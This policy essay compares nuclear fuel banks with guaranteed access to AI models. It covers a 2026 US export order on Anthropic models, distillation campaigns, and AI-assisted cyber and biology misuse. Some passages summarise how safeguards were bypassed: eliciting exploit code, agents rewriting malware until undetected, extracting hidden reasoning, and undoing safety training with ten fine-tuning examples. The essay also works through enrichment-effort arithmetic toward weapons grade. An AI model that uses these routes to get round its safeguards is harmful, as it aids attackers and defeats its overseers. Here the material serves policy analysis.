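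The IAEA bank is the only reserve that no supplier government owns or stores. It began when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American foundation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. Laura Holgate, an NTI vice-president, said at the IAEA's General Conference in 2006 that the offer required the agency to approve a reserve within two years and member states to add $100 million in money or uranium. She thought the stock would almost certainly have to be outside the six main supplier countries to be a credible back-up.

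Donors eventually provided about $150 million, meant to cover the uranium and about 20 years of running costs. The United States gave about $49 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan opened the storage building in August 2017. The first uranium arrived from the French company Orano in October 2019, 13 years after NTI's offer. Kazatomprom delivered the rest that December.

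### A request to the IAEA bank

A state that wanted uranium from the bank would go through these steps:

1. **Grounds.** The state shows that exceptional, non-commercial circumstances have interrupted its supply, and that it cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way. A quarrel over price does not count.
2. **Eligibility.** It must be an IAEA member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The agency must have concluded that the state has not diverted declared material, and the board must have no safeguards problem there under consideration. The state does not need an Additional Protocol, and having its own enrichment plant does not disqualify it.
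3. **Decision.** The director general decides by these criteria, without a vote of the board.
4. **Contract.** The state promises to use the uranium only for civil power and to meet standards of safety and protection. It may not enrich the uranium further or reprocess the spent fuel without the agency's consent.
5. **Payment.** It pays the market price in advance.
6. **Delivery.** The uranium leaves Kazakhstan as hexafluoride, and the customer has to find a company to turn it into fuel assemblies for its reactor.
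7. **Replenishment.** The agency uses the payment to buy more uranium.

Holgate had suggested charging the price in the customer's broken contract. That would have stopped a state from staging a dispute to buy more cheaply, but the agency might not have been able to afford to replace the fuel. Charging the market price keeps the bank solvent, though a customer in a real emergency would probably pay a high price.

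Eligibility rules were the hardest part politically. More than 100 countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, which held 14 of the 35 seats on the board in 2011, feared that guaranteed fuel was a first step towards restricting enrichment. Britain's original bond required an Additional Protocol, but the approved version dropped this requirement. Harvey thought supporters lost little by the change, because the aim was to let states rely on the market, and a reserve that more states can use reassures more of them.

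The transport route out of the bank is also a weakness. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA arranged transit through Russia and China. A customer that had fallen out with both countries might struggle to collect its uranium.

### What an unused reserve can show

No state is publicly known to have drawn on the IAEA bank or the Russian or American reserve, and no customer is known to have invoked the British-led assurance. One possible reason is that the market already supplies customers reliably. The reserves may also discourage suppliers from cutting anyone off, because a cut-off that the IAEA can undo puts less pressure on the customer. A third possibility is that the states most likely to be refused fuel do not qualify for help. Iran, for example, could not have used the IAEA bank while its safeguards case was before the board.

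The lack of requests doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the director general would approve a request that a major power opposed. It is also little evidence of whether fuel banks discourage enrichment programmes. Harvey wrote that a state seeking enrichment for prestige, or for the option of a bomb, would "remain unconstrained" by fuel banks. No state has clearly given up a planned enrichment plant because of a fuel bank. The United Arab Emirates helped pay for the IAEA bank, but it had promised not to enrich uranium in 2009, before the board approved the bank.

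### Why customers doubt the promises

In the early 1970s the United States sold nearly all the enrichment available outside the communist countries. In mid-1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts because it had sold all its planned capacity, and it made some existing orders, including foreign ones, conditional. This was a failure of planning rather than a political embargo, but customers learned that they had only one supplier. The decision strengthened the case for Eurodif and Urenco. Brazil, whose first power reactor depended on American fuel, agreed in 1975 to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. A modern fuel bank might not have covered this case, because the cause was commercial.

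In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, Congress made safeguards on all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's nuclear activities a condition of American exports, and told the president to renegotiate existing agreements. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India refused the new condition, American deliveries ended, and France took over as supplier in 1982. The European Community also lost American shipments briefly in 1978, until it agreed to discuss the terms. Presidents then renewed the Community's exemption every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996. Congress had good non-proliferation reasons for the law, but foreign customers learned from it that Congress could change the terms of a signed agreement.

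Iran's dispute with France over Eurodif is less one-sided than Iranian officials usually suggest. After the 1979 revolution, Iran cancelled its French reactors, stopped paying Eurodif and asked for its $1 billion loan back. Eurodif claimed compensation for the cancelled enrichment contracts, and French courts froze the loan. Iran later revived its nuclear plans and asked for its share of the uranium, which France refused to deliver. France began repaying the loan in 1986, while Lebanese groups close to Iran were holding French hostages, and the two governments settled in 1991. Iran received about $1.6 billion in all and kept its indirect shareholding, but never got any enriched uranium.

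Iran had broken its contracts first and had no working reactor to refuel, though France kept Iran's money for years. A fuel bank would not have resolved the dispute, because it protects reactors against interrupted supply and does not settle a partner's claim to its share of a plant.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused the largest disruption so far. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and had been supplying about a quarter of the enrichment American utilities used. In 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers possible until the end of 2027, and Russia responded by restricting exports to the United States. The price of enrichment roughly tripled between early 2022 and late 2024.

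This time both governments were cutting off a trade that their companies wanted to continue, and neither customers nor suppliers could count on the contracts. Reactors kept running because of stocks, waivers and Western suppliers. The tightest shortage was in fuel assemblies rather than enriched uranium, and a reserve of uranium hexafluoride cannot help a customer that has nobody to make its fuel. Several countries in Eastern Europe have Soviet-designed reactors, and when the war began Russia was the only maker of assemblies for the smaller type. The American company Westinghouse first loaded its own version into a Ukrainian reactor in September 2023. Holgate had foreseen this difficulty in 2006 and suggested licensing alternative fuel makers in advance.

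### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

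NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's account of the letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence to export either of two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

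Governments and Anthropic gave different accounts of the grounds:

- **The letter** gave a legal reason but little evidence. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models.
- **Anthropic** understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got the model to find a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could write the same demonstration.
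- **Jeffrey Kessler**, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed it, and said the law did not require them to.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the danger was small, but the company was judging its own product and the government has not published its evaluation. Even if the concern was justified, barring all foreigners was a crude response to a risk of Chinese or Russian espionage.

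The letter's legal basis was also new, because it treated remote use of a model as an export. The American law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the letter's position follows from the regulations, since a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

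Access came back in stages, and not for everyone:

| Users | Lost access | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers of Fable 5, in every country | 12 June | Restored 1 July |
| Selected American organisations using Mythos 5 | 12 June | Government approval on 26 June |
| The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Accounts differ | Testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 |
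| Britain's AI Security Institute | Had tested the first Mythos | Not given Mythos 5.1, by September |

The June letter that restored access to Mythos 5 for listed organisations also let Lutnick change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June.

Sources disagree about whether ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that it got access on 2 June and lost it ten days later. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic proposed access in late May but that months of negotiation over its terms followed. The European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA had received the model and was testing it, which fits Bloomberg's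 account better. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey may have mistaken the announcement of the offer for access itself.

### How governments responded

The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Brussels then negotiated with the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States and had helped test Fable's safeguards, so few other governments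 could have expected better treatment.

At the G7 summit a few days after the order, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries or companies access to advanced American models. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be turned off at any moment (Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). French politicians called for home-grown AI, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The European Commission had already proposed on 3 June to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but had not decided how to pay for it.

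The episode probably did more to advance these plans than any argument about sovereignty, just as the American halt of 1974 advanced European enrichment. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and a European government that builds its own models will pay for them for decades. Some of the experts Nolan interviewed would prefer smaller, more efficient models to a race with American companies.

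Lifting the order did not return things to how they were before it. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). British security officials worried in September that losing early access to Mythos 5.1 might be a sign of things to come, according to an unnamed government source quoted in ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). No public order required Anthropic to leave out the British institute, and the company has not explained its decision. A customer may therefore find it hard to tell whether a government or a supplier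 has refused it access.

### A stored model

Governments could copy the fuel bank by depositing a model with a neutral body, which would run it for states that had lost access. The IAEA bank works because the suppliers handed over the uranium in advance. The agency owns it, holds it in a country that did not supply most of it, and can supply a customer without asking the original seller. An AI bank would need the same arrangement, with the weights already on the neutral body's computers before any dispute.

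Uranium is well suited to a fuel bank because it can be stored for a long time. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the material that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 will be just as good in 2049 if the agency maintains the cylinders. Reactors built decades apart can use it.

A stored model keeps working too, but its value depends on the other models available. Anthropic first showed Mythos in April 2026, released Mythos 5 in June and had Mythos 5.1 by September. When ENISA finally got Mythos 5, it was no longer the latest version. This matters a great deal in cybersecurity, because a defender wants to find the flaws that an attacker with a newer model would find.

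Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by three months. If that gap holds and the bank takes a new deposit once a year, the stored model would be the best available when deposited, but a free model would match it after three months. For the other nine months, a refused client would do better to download the free one. To offer a stronger model than clients could download, the bank would have to renew its deposit about every three months. Each renewal needs the supplier's consent, so a supplier could let the reserve become outdated by doing nothing. An older model might still be worth storing for a client whose hospitals or tax office had built their software around it.

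The bank could not safely hand the weights to the client. A state can burn 30 tonnes of low-enriched uranium only once, but a client that kept a copy of the weights would hold the technology itself and could go on using it after the emergency ended.

A bank that runs the model itself avoids this, but it would be a much larger undertaking than a guarded warehouse because it would need its own computing cluster, engineers and strong security. Its host could also seize the weights. Germany proposed something similar for enrichment in 2008, with a state ceding land to the IAEA for a plant outside any supplier's jurisdiction. Harvey thought this was a distant prospect because the agency would have had to take on so much, and nobody has built it.

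American law would also apply to the deposit abroad. Lutnick's order covered re-export and transfers within a foreign country as well as export from the United States. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally dropped its general control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), but it could still impose controls on a single company by letter, as it did in June. Before anyone relied on an AI bank, the American government would have to promise in writing not to interfere with the deposited copies.

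### Reserved computing time

A group of states could instead keep computing power on standby and use it to run public models or their own. The reserve would not go out of date as quickly as a stored model, because its users could load whatever model was best at the time. It would cost more to keep, since unused chip time is lost.

Suppose the group reserves 1,000 advanced chips at $2 an hour each. The bill is about $17.5 million a year whether or not anyone uses them, so in under nine years the group would spend as much as donors gave to the IAEA bank. The chips would also need replacing every few years. The group could cut the bill by renting the chips to researchers who agree to stop at short notice.

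Computing time also gives its user some capability. A thousand chips are far too few to train a leading model but enough to retrain a smaller one for a forbidden purpose, so the host would have to know who was using them and roughly what for. A supplier can interrupt this reserve too. An American rule of November 2026 restricts advanced chips for data centres abroad that provide a certain amount of remote computing to Chinese companies, so a host that broke the terms might be unable to buy replacement chips.

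### Guarantees between providers

The cheapest reserve would be a promise by one AI company to take on another's clients. This would protect against bankruptcy, technical failure or a commercial dispute. It would have done little in June 2026 if both companies had been American, because the same department could have written to both. The partners therefore have to be subject to different governments. The obvious European candidate is the French company Mistral, but its models lag behind the American ones, so clients would be moved to a weaker service.

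Governments could add to such a promise on the model of the British bond. The supplier's government would agree in advance on when it may cut off a friendly state, and a neutral body would certify whether the client had kept its commitments. Lutnick's order came without notice or published evidence and provided for no outside judgement. A government that wanted to stay free to act in a real emergency might still accept a narrower rule, under which sudden restrictions apply only to the newest model and clients keep the previous one for, say, 90 days. Something close to this happened by accident in June, when Anthropic's older models kept running. As with the nuclear bond, no court could enforce the promise, but a breach would at least be visible.

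Clients would also have to prepare for a cut-off, as owners of Soviet-designed reactors learned to do. Software built around one model often behaves differently with another, so a government that first switched on the day of a cut-off would find faults in its services that week. It could avoid many of these faults by sending a small share of its ordinary work, perhaps a twentieth, to a second provider throughout the year.

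## Do AI outputs give away capability in a way that enriched uranium does not?

A fuel contract and hosted access to an AI model both work only if the customer cannot use the product to develop the means of making more. Reactor fuel meets this condition fairly well, since nobody can learn to build a centrifuge by examining it. But most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade has already been done by the time the customer receives the fuel.

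### The work inside reactor fuel

Engineers calculate separative work with a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. To find a plant's separative work, they multiply each stream's value by its mass, add the results for the product and the waste, and subtract the result for the feed.

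Suppose a state makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent in two steps. First, a plant enriches natural uranium to 4 per cent and leaves waste at 0.3 per cent. Then other cascades enrich the 4 per cent material to 90 per cent, and their leftover uranium, which is at the natural level, can go through the plant again.

| Step | Feed | Product | Left over | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 kg at 0.71 per cent | 27 kg at 4 per cent | 217 kg at 0.3 per cent | 143 SWU |
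| 2 | 27 kg at 4 per cent | 1 kg at 90 per cent | 26 kg at 0.71 per cent | 50 SWU |

The first step takes 143 of the 193 SWU, about three-quarters. The IAEA group's lower figure of six-tenths, for 3.5 per cent uranium, matches a calculation in which the second step also strips its leftover uranium down to 0.3 per cent. That saves uranium but moves more of the work into the second step, so a state in a hurry with plenty of fuel would have no reason to do it.

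A state making a weapon with 25 kg of 90 per cent uranium would need about 4,800 SWU if it started from natural uranium, but only about 1,200 if it started from 680 kg of 4 per cent uranium. With 5,000 first-generation Iranian centrifuges, the work would take almost a year from natural uranium and three months from 4 per cent uranium. A large reactor uses about 21 tonnes of fuel a year, enough for 30 such weapons.

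This head start helps only a customer that already has an enrichment plant, declared or hidden. The fuel arrives as ceramic pellets sealed in metal tubes, so the customer would first have to turn it back into gas. Inspectors also count the fuel assemblies.

Using the fuel in a reactor removes this risk by burning up most of the uranium-235, but it also makes plutonium, which a state can extract if it has a reprocessing plant. This is why fuel leasing, in which the supplier takes back the spent fuel and the customer keeps only the electricity, has attracted interest. Russia and Iran agreed to such terms in 2005 for the Bushehr reactor. Leasing remains uncommon because few governments will accept foreign nuclear waste.

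AI outputs cannot be leased the way nuclear fuel can, because a client can copy an answer before returning it, and using the answer does not consume it.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original 2015 technique, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. Companies that sell hosted access do not reveal these probabilities, so a rival has to collect a large number of requests and text answers and train its model to produce similar answers. Developers also routinely and legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

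The most useful text for training another model is the reasoning that the teacher model writes out before it answers, because this shows how the teacher reached its conclusion. Providers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and their rivals look for ways to make the model reveal it.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this around the release of R1 in early 2025. The first detailed counts came a year later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, gives much larger numbers:

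| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Some of the companies used real people's requests instead of inventing their own. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' questions to Claude, passed the answers off as their own models' work and kept copies for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, probably to collect the conversations.

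These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese government has rejected the charges and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese AI. The same article adds that Thinking Machines, an American company, reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes the American campaign as an effort to keep access to the best AI in line with American interests.

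*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, supports the accusations. The agencies name six companies and call distillation the core of those companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also think the Chinese government probably knew. But their account of DeepSeek is careless about dates. They say the company drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of those models existed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is on the list, was not released until that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't show how DeepSeek made the original R1.

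### How much ability the copy gets

People who train models tend to be more sceptical than the agencies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's February accusations, describes the gains from distillation as uneven. A laboratory that is weak in some area can improve a great deal by training on a strong model's answers in that area. In other cases, training on a particular model's outputs has made the new model worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand.

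The article also estimates the amount of text. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. That was enough to matter, since Olmo 3, an open American model, used about 20 billion for the same stage of its training, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a difference. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although Alibaba would not have trained on all of them.

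A copier needs more than a model's text. Leading developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its successes and failures. The copier's model has to generate those attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power at this stage, and another model's answers can't replace them. The Interconnects article gives this as a reason to doubt that distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories' later training. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that distilled text mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning. The researcher suspects that Chinese laboratories copy from other models because it is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and that they could hire Chinese experts if they had to.

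Anthropic disagrees about the size of the effect. In its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. The student model gained general reasoning without the original model's safeguards, so it could become more capable in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the result is plausible because general reasoning helps with nearly every task.

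Distillation probably does more to help a follower catch up than to put it ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with little computing power to compete: finding better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. If copying spared followers a lot of experiments, they should spend a larger share of their computing power on final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's spending fitted it and Z.ai's did not. With only three companies to compare, Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive.

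Anyone copying a model therefore still needs a capable team and substantial computing power, though less than the original developer. They can avoid the most expensive stage by taking a model whose weights are public and training it further on the copied answers. This increases the risk for the three-government consortium described earlier, because its clients need not train anything from scratch.

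Suppose client D gives 200,000 civil servants access, and each sends 20 requests a day. That makes 4 million exchanges a day, more than Alibaba managed at its peak, and D would pass Alibaba's three-month total after 38 working days. D would not need false accounts, because it could keep its own records, as most governments are obliged to do. Those records would be less useful than Alibaba's, because they would mostly concern letters, forms and summaries and would not contain the model's working. But they would be suitable for training a model to do the same office work, so D could become less dependent on the consortium in the areas where it used the service most.

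The contract could forbid D to train on the records. The founders would have trouble checking D's compliance from its files, and would do better to monitor its chips.

### When the answer is itself the danger

Reactor fuel does nothing harmful on its own. Some AI outputs can do harm without the user learning anything, because the AI does the work. Cyber operations are the clearest case so far.

In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, probably linked to Russian intelligence, that attacked more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had AI agents test whether security products could detect its malicious software. If a product detected it, the agents rewrote the software and tested it again until it went undetected. People chose the targets and adjusted the instructions. In another case, criminals went from one stolen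 login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Others copied login data from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

All these attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, but its report covers only the operations it caught.

A provider sees each request and can end access at once, but Anthropic often stopped these operations only after the attackers had taken the data, and closing an account does not recover it. One group worked for about three weeks with an access key it had stolen from a victim, so the provider saw an innocent company's account.

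Biology is harder to police than hacking because the same request may serve medicine or a weapon. Anthropic describes two research projects that used Claude to redesign toxins, both with stated medical aims and links to state research programmes. Its filters, built to keep known weapons from novices, let nearly all of the work through, as intended. The company concluded that a filter "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when the user's intent is unclear. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for vetted users.

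### What novices could do in a laboratory

The best experiment so far found that AI models gave little help to people with no laboratory experience. In a randomised trial held in summer 2025 and published in February 2026, 153 novices tried a series of practical tasks like those needed to work with viruses. Half could use the leading AI models of the time, and the other half had only the internet.

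Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

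The result fits what Iran's engineers found with their centrifuges, that written advice is of limited help when the work depends on hands-on skill. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a useful effect, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. The trial also tested novices, whereas the toxin researchers in Anthropic's report were already trained and may have gained more.

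### A model that helps to build its rival

Outputs can pass on capability in a third way, when the client has the model work on AI. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study model design. Zhipu had it grade other models' answers, filter training data and write tasks. SenseTime used it to write the software for its own distillation and to start and monitor training runs. None of this required copying the model, and much of it would look like ordinary programming to the provider.

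The leading laboratories report a growing role for AI in their own research, with reservations:

- Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.
- OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

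An outside test was less favourable to the agents. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July that AI agents had done all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. So the agents seem to be better at carrying out research than at judging it. A client state that starts with few engineers could still gain a lot from this, because it is short of people who can do either.

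This help may not close the gap between the client and the founders. Epoch AI points out that a shared method changes the competition only if it helps laboratories with little computing power more than it helps the others. The founders would be using the same model, probably in a newer version, on much larger clusters. But a client may only want a model good enough to do without the founders, in which case it doesn't matter how far ahead they are.

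Enriched uranium does not give away capability as AI outputs can. A power station gives its owner trained operators and a reason to study nuclear physics, but the owner cannot learn to design centrifuges from the electricity it produces.

### Limiting what clients can take

Providers have several defences, and each one makes the service less useful to honest clients:

| Defence | What it makes harder | What honest clients lose |
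|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | False accounts and resale | Privacy, and quick access for people who can't prove who they are |
| Usage limits | Collecting answers in bulk | The largest projects, such as searching all of a government's software for flaws |
| Hiding the model's working | The most valuable kind of copying | A way to check how the model reached its answer |
| Automatic monitoring | Copying and dangerous requests | Confidentiality, and some legitimate requests that the filter blocks |
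| Narrow tools in place of a general model | Nearly all of the above | Uses that the provider did not foresee |

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claims that new measures have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. The measures limit how reasoning can move between accounts, and a two-stage filter looks for attempts to extract it. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says the filter wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

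The company is measuring its own success and describes its evidence as preliminary. Even if the figures hold, cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90 to 99 per cent would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million. The upper figure is close to the total for all three laboratories that alarmed Anthropic in February. The filter's error rate also matters more for a state than for a single user. With 4 million requests a day from D, the filter could block up to 4,000 legitimate ones daily, including some from hospitals or the police.

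The defences also cost the provider money. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by turning away suspected copiers, and that it caps persistent offenders' usage and charges them for blocked requests. In February, the Interconnects article described fully preventing distillation as almost impossible while companies sold access through APIs. A company could close its API and offer the model only through its own products, but the article called it unlikely that any leading laboratory would.

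Those who copy models can also switch suppliers. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and moved to another American company's leading model and an older version of Claude. Its employees said they chose these because their safeguards were weaker. The resulting model, GLM-5.3, became the best at hacking of any model with public weights, according to an American government centre's assessment cited by Anthropic. Strong defences at one company protected that company's model but did little to stop the ability from spreading. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has the same weakness, although its members have at least agreed on common conditions.

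The American agencies also recommend subtly altering answers when a provider suspects copying. This might work against a thief, but it would be a poor idea for a consortium. Clients already worry about refusals, which they can at least see. If they knew that the founders might secretly make answers worse, they could not trust any answer or tell a partial cut-off from an ordinary mistake.

A consortium would have some advantages over a company that sells to the public. It would have ten known clients instead of anonymous accounts. It could also hold each government responsible for its users, much as a uranium supplier requires customers to get its consent before passing material on. Limited access seems to help. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos 5, although it reports one case of distillation involving its strongest models. But restricting access also means that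 very few people benefit from a model like Mythos 5.

Clients would also want to adapt the model to their own languages and laws, which opens another gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a hosted model's safety training through the provider's own customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. The founders would therefore have to test every adapted version before clients could use it, which would slow down customisation, the feature that smaller states might value most.

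Narrow tools are the safest form of access. A system that reads X-rays or forecasts floods can't write malicious software, and a client that copied it would gain only the same narrow ability. Such a tool resembles low-enriched uranium because the supplier limits its uses before delivery, whereas the supplier of a general model can only refuse dangerous requests as they arrive. But clients want general models largely because they don't know in advance what they will need, and ten clients with different needs might ask for hundreds of separate tools. A mixture seems most practical, with narrow tools for biology and other dangerous subjects, a general model with monitoring for everyday work, and a small vetted programme for the rest.

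Too many restrictions would drive clients away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that users who can't get what they want through supervised channels turn to unsupervised ones, and reports a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. A civil servant in D who finds the official model slow or overcautious could also turn to an unsupervised one.

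### What a sealed consortium could still withhold

The consortium's power over its clients depends on how much better its models are than the free ones. Since January 2026, the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, which had estimated three months in October 2025. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

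Another measure suggests that followers are getting faster. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of each new generation has halved with every generation. The two findings are compatible, because an open model may match that first model quickly but after the leaders have already improved on it. SemiAnalysis concedes that benchmarks do not capture everything, and the Interconnects article suggests that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look slightly closer to the leaders than they are.

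If the four-month figure is right, a client that lost access to the consortium's model would fall back by about four months of progress. That would hardly matter for letters and forms. It would matter more to a team defending a power grid against attackers who had the newer model, and it might also matter for the most difficult scientific work.

An enrichment supplier can withhold far more than an AI consortium can. A state without centrifuges that can't find another supplier needs years to build a plant, so nuclear suppliers can ask for a lot in return, as the United States did when the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment. An AI consortium that asked its clients to give up building their own models would be offering them a lead of about four months, and most governments would want more in return.

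Three things could strengthen the consortium's position. Running a large open model takes chips that many states lack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud centres with specialised AI chips. Other states could run smaller models on ordinary servers, but would be more than four months behind. Companies might also stop publishing their weights, and the free models would then stop improving. Finally, if distillation explains part of the followers' speed, effective defences against it would lengthen the lag. Nobody knows by how much, because the practitioners and the agencies disagree about how heavily the followers depend on it.

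The lag also depends on who is outside the consortium. If A, B and C were the only governments whose companies could train leading models, and they stopped publishing weights, the free models would fall behind within a year. If China or an American company stayed outside and kept releasing good models, the founders would withhold very little even if their own data centres were perfectly secure.

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that export controls on a technology like AI only delay competitors, and that governments should decide how to use the delay. A consortium might use four months to find and repair the software flaws that its newest model can exploit, before a free model can find them. Clients would benefit even if they never used the model, and they could not extract much capability from a repaired program.
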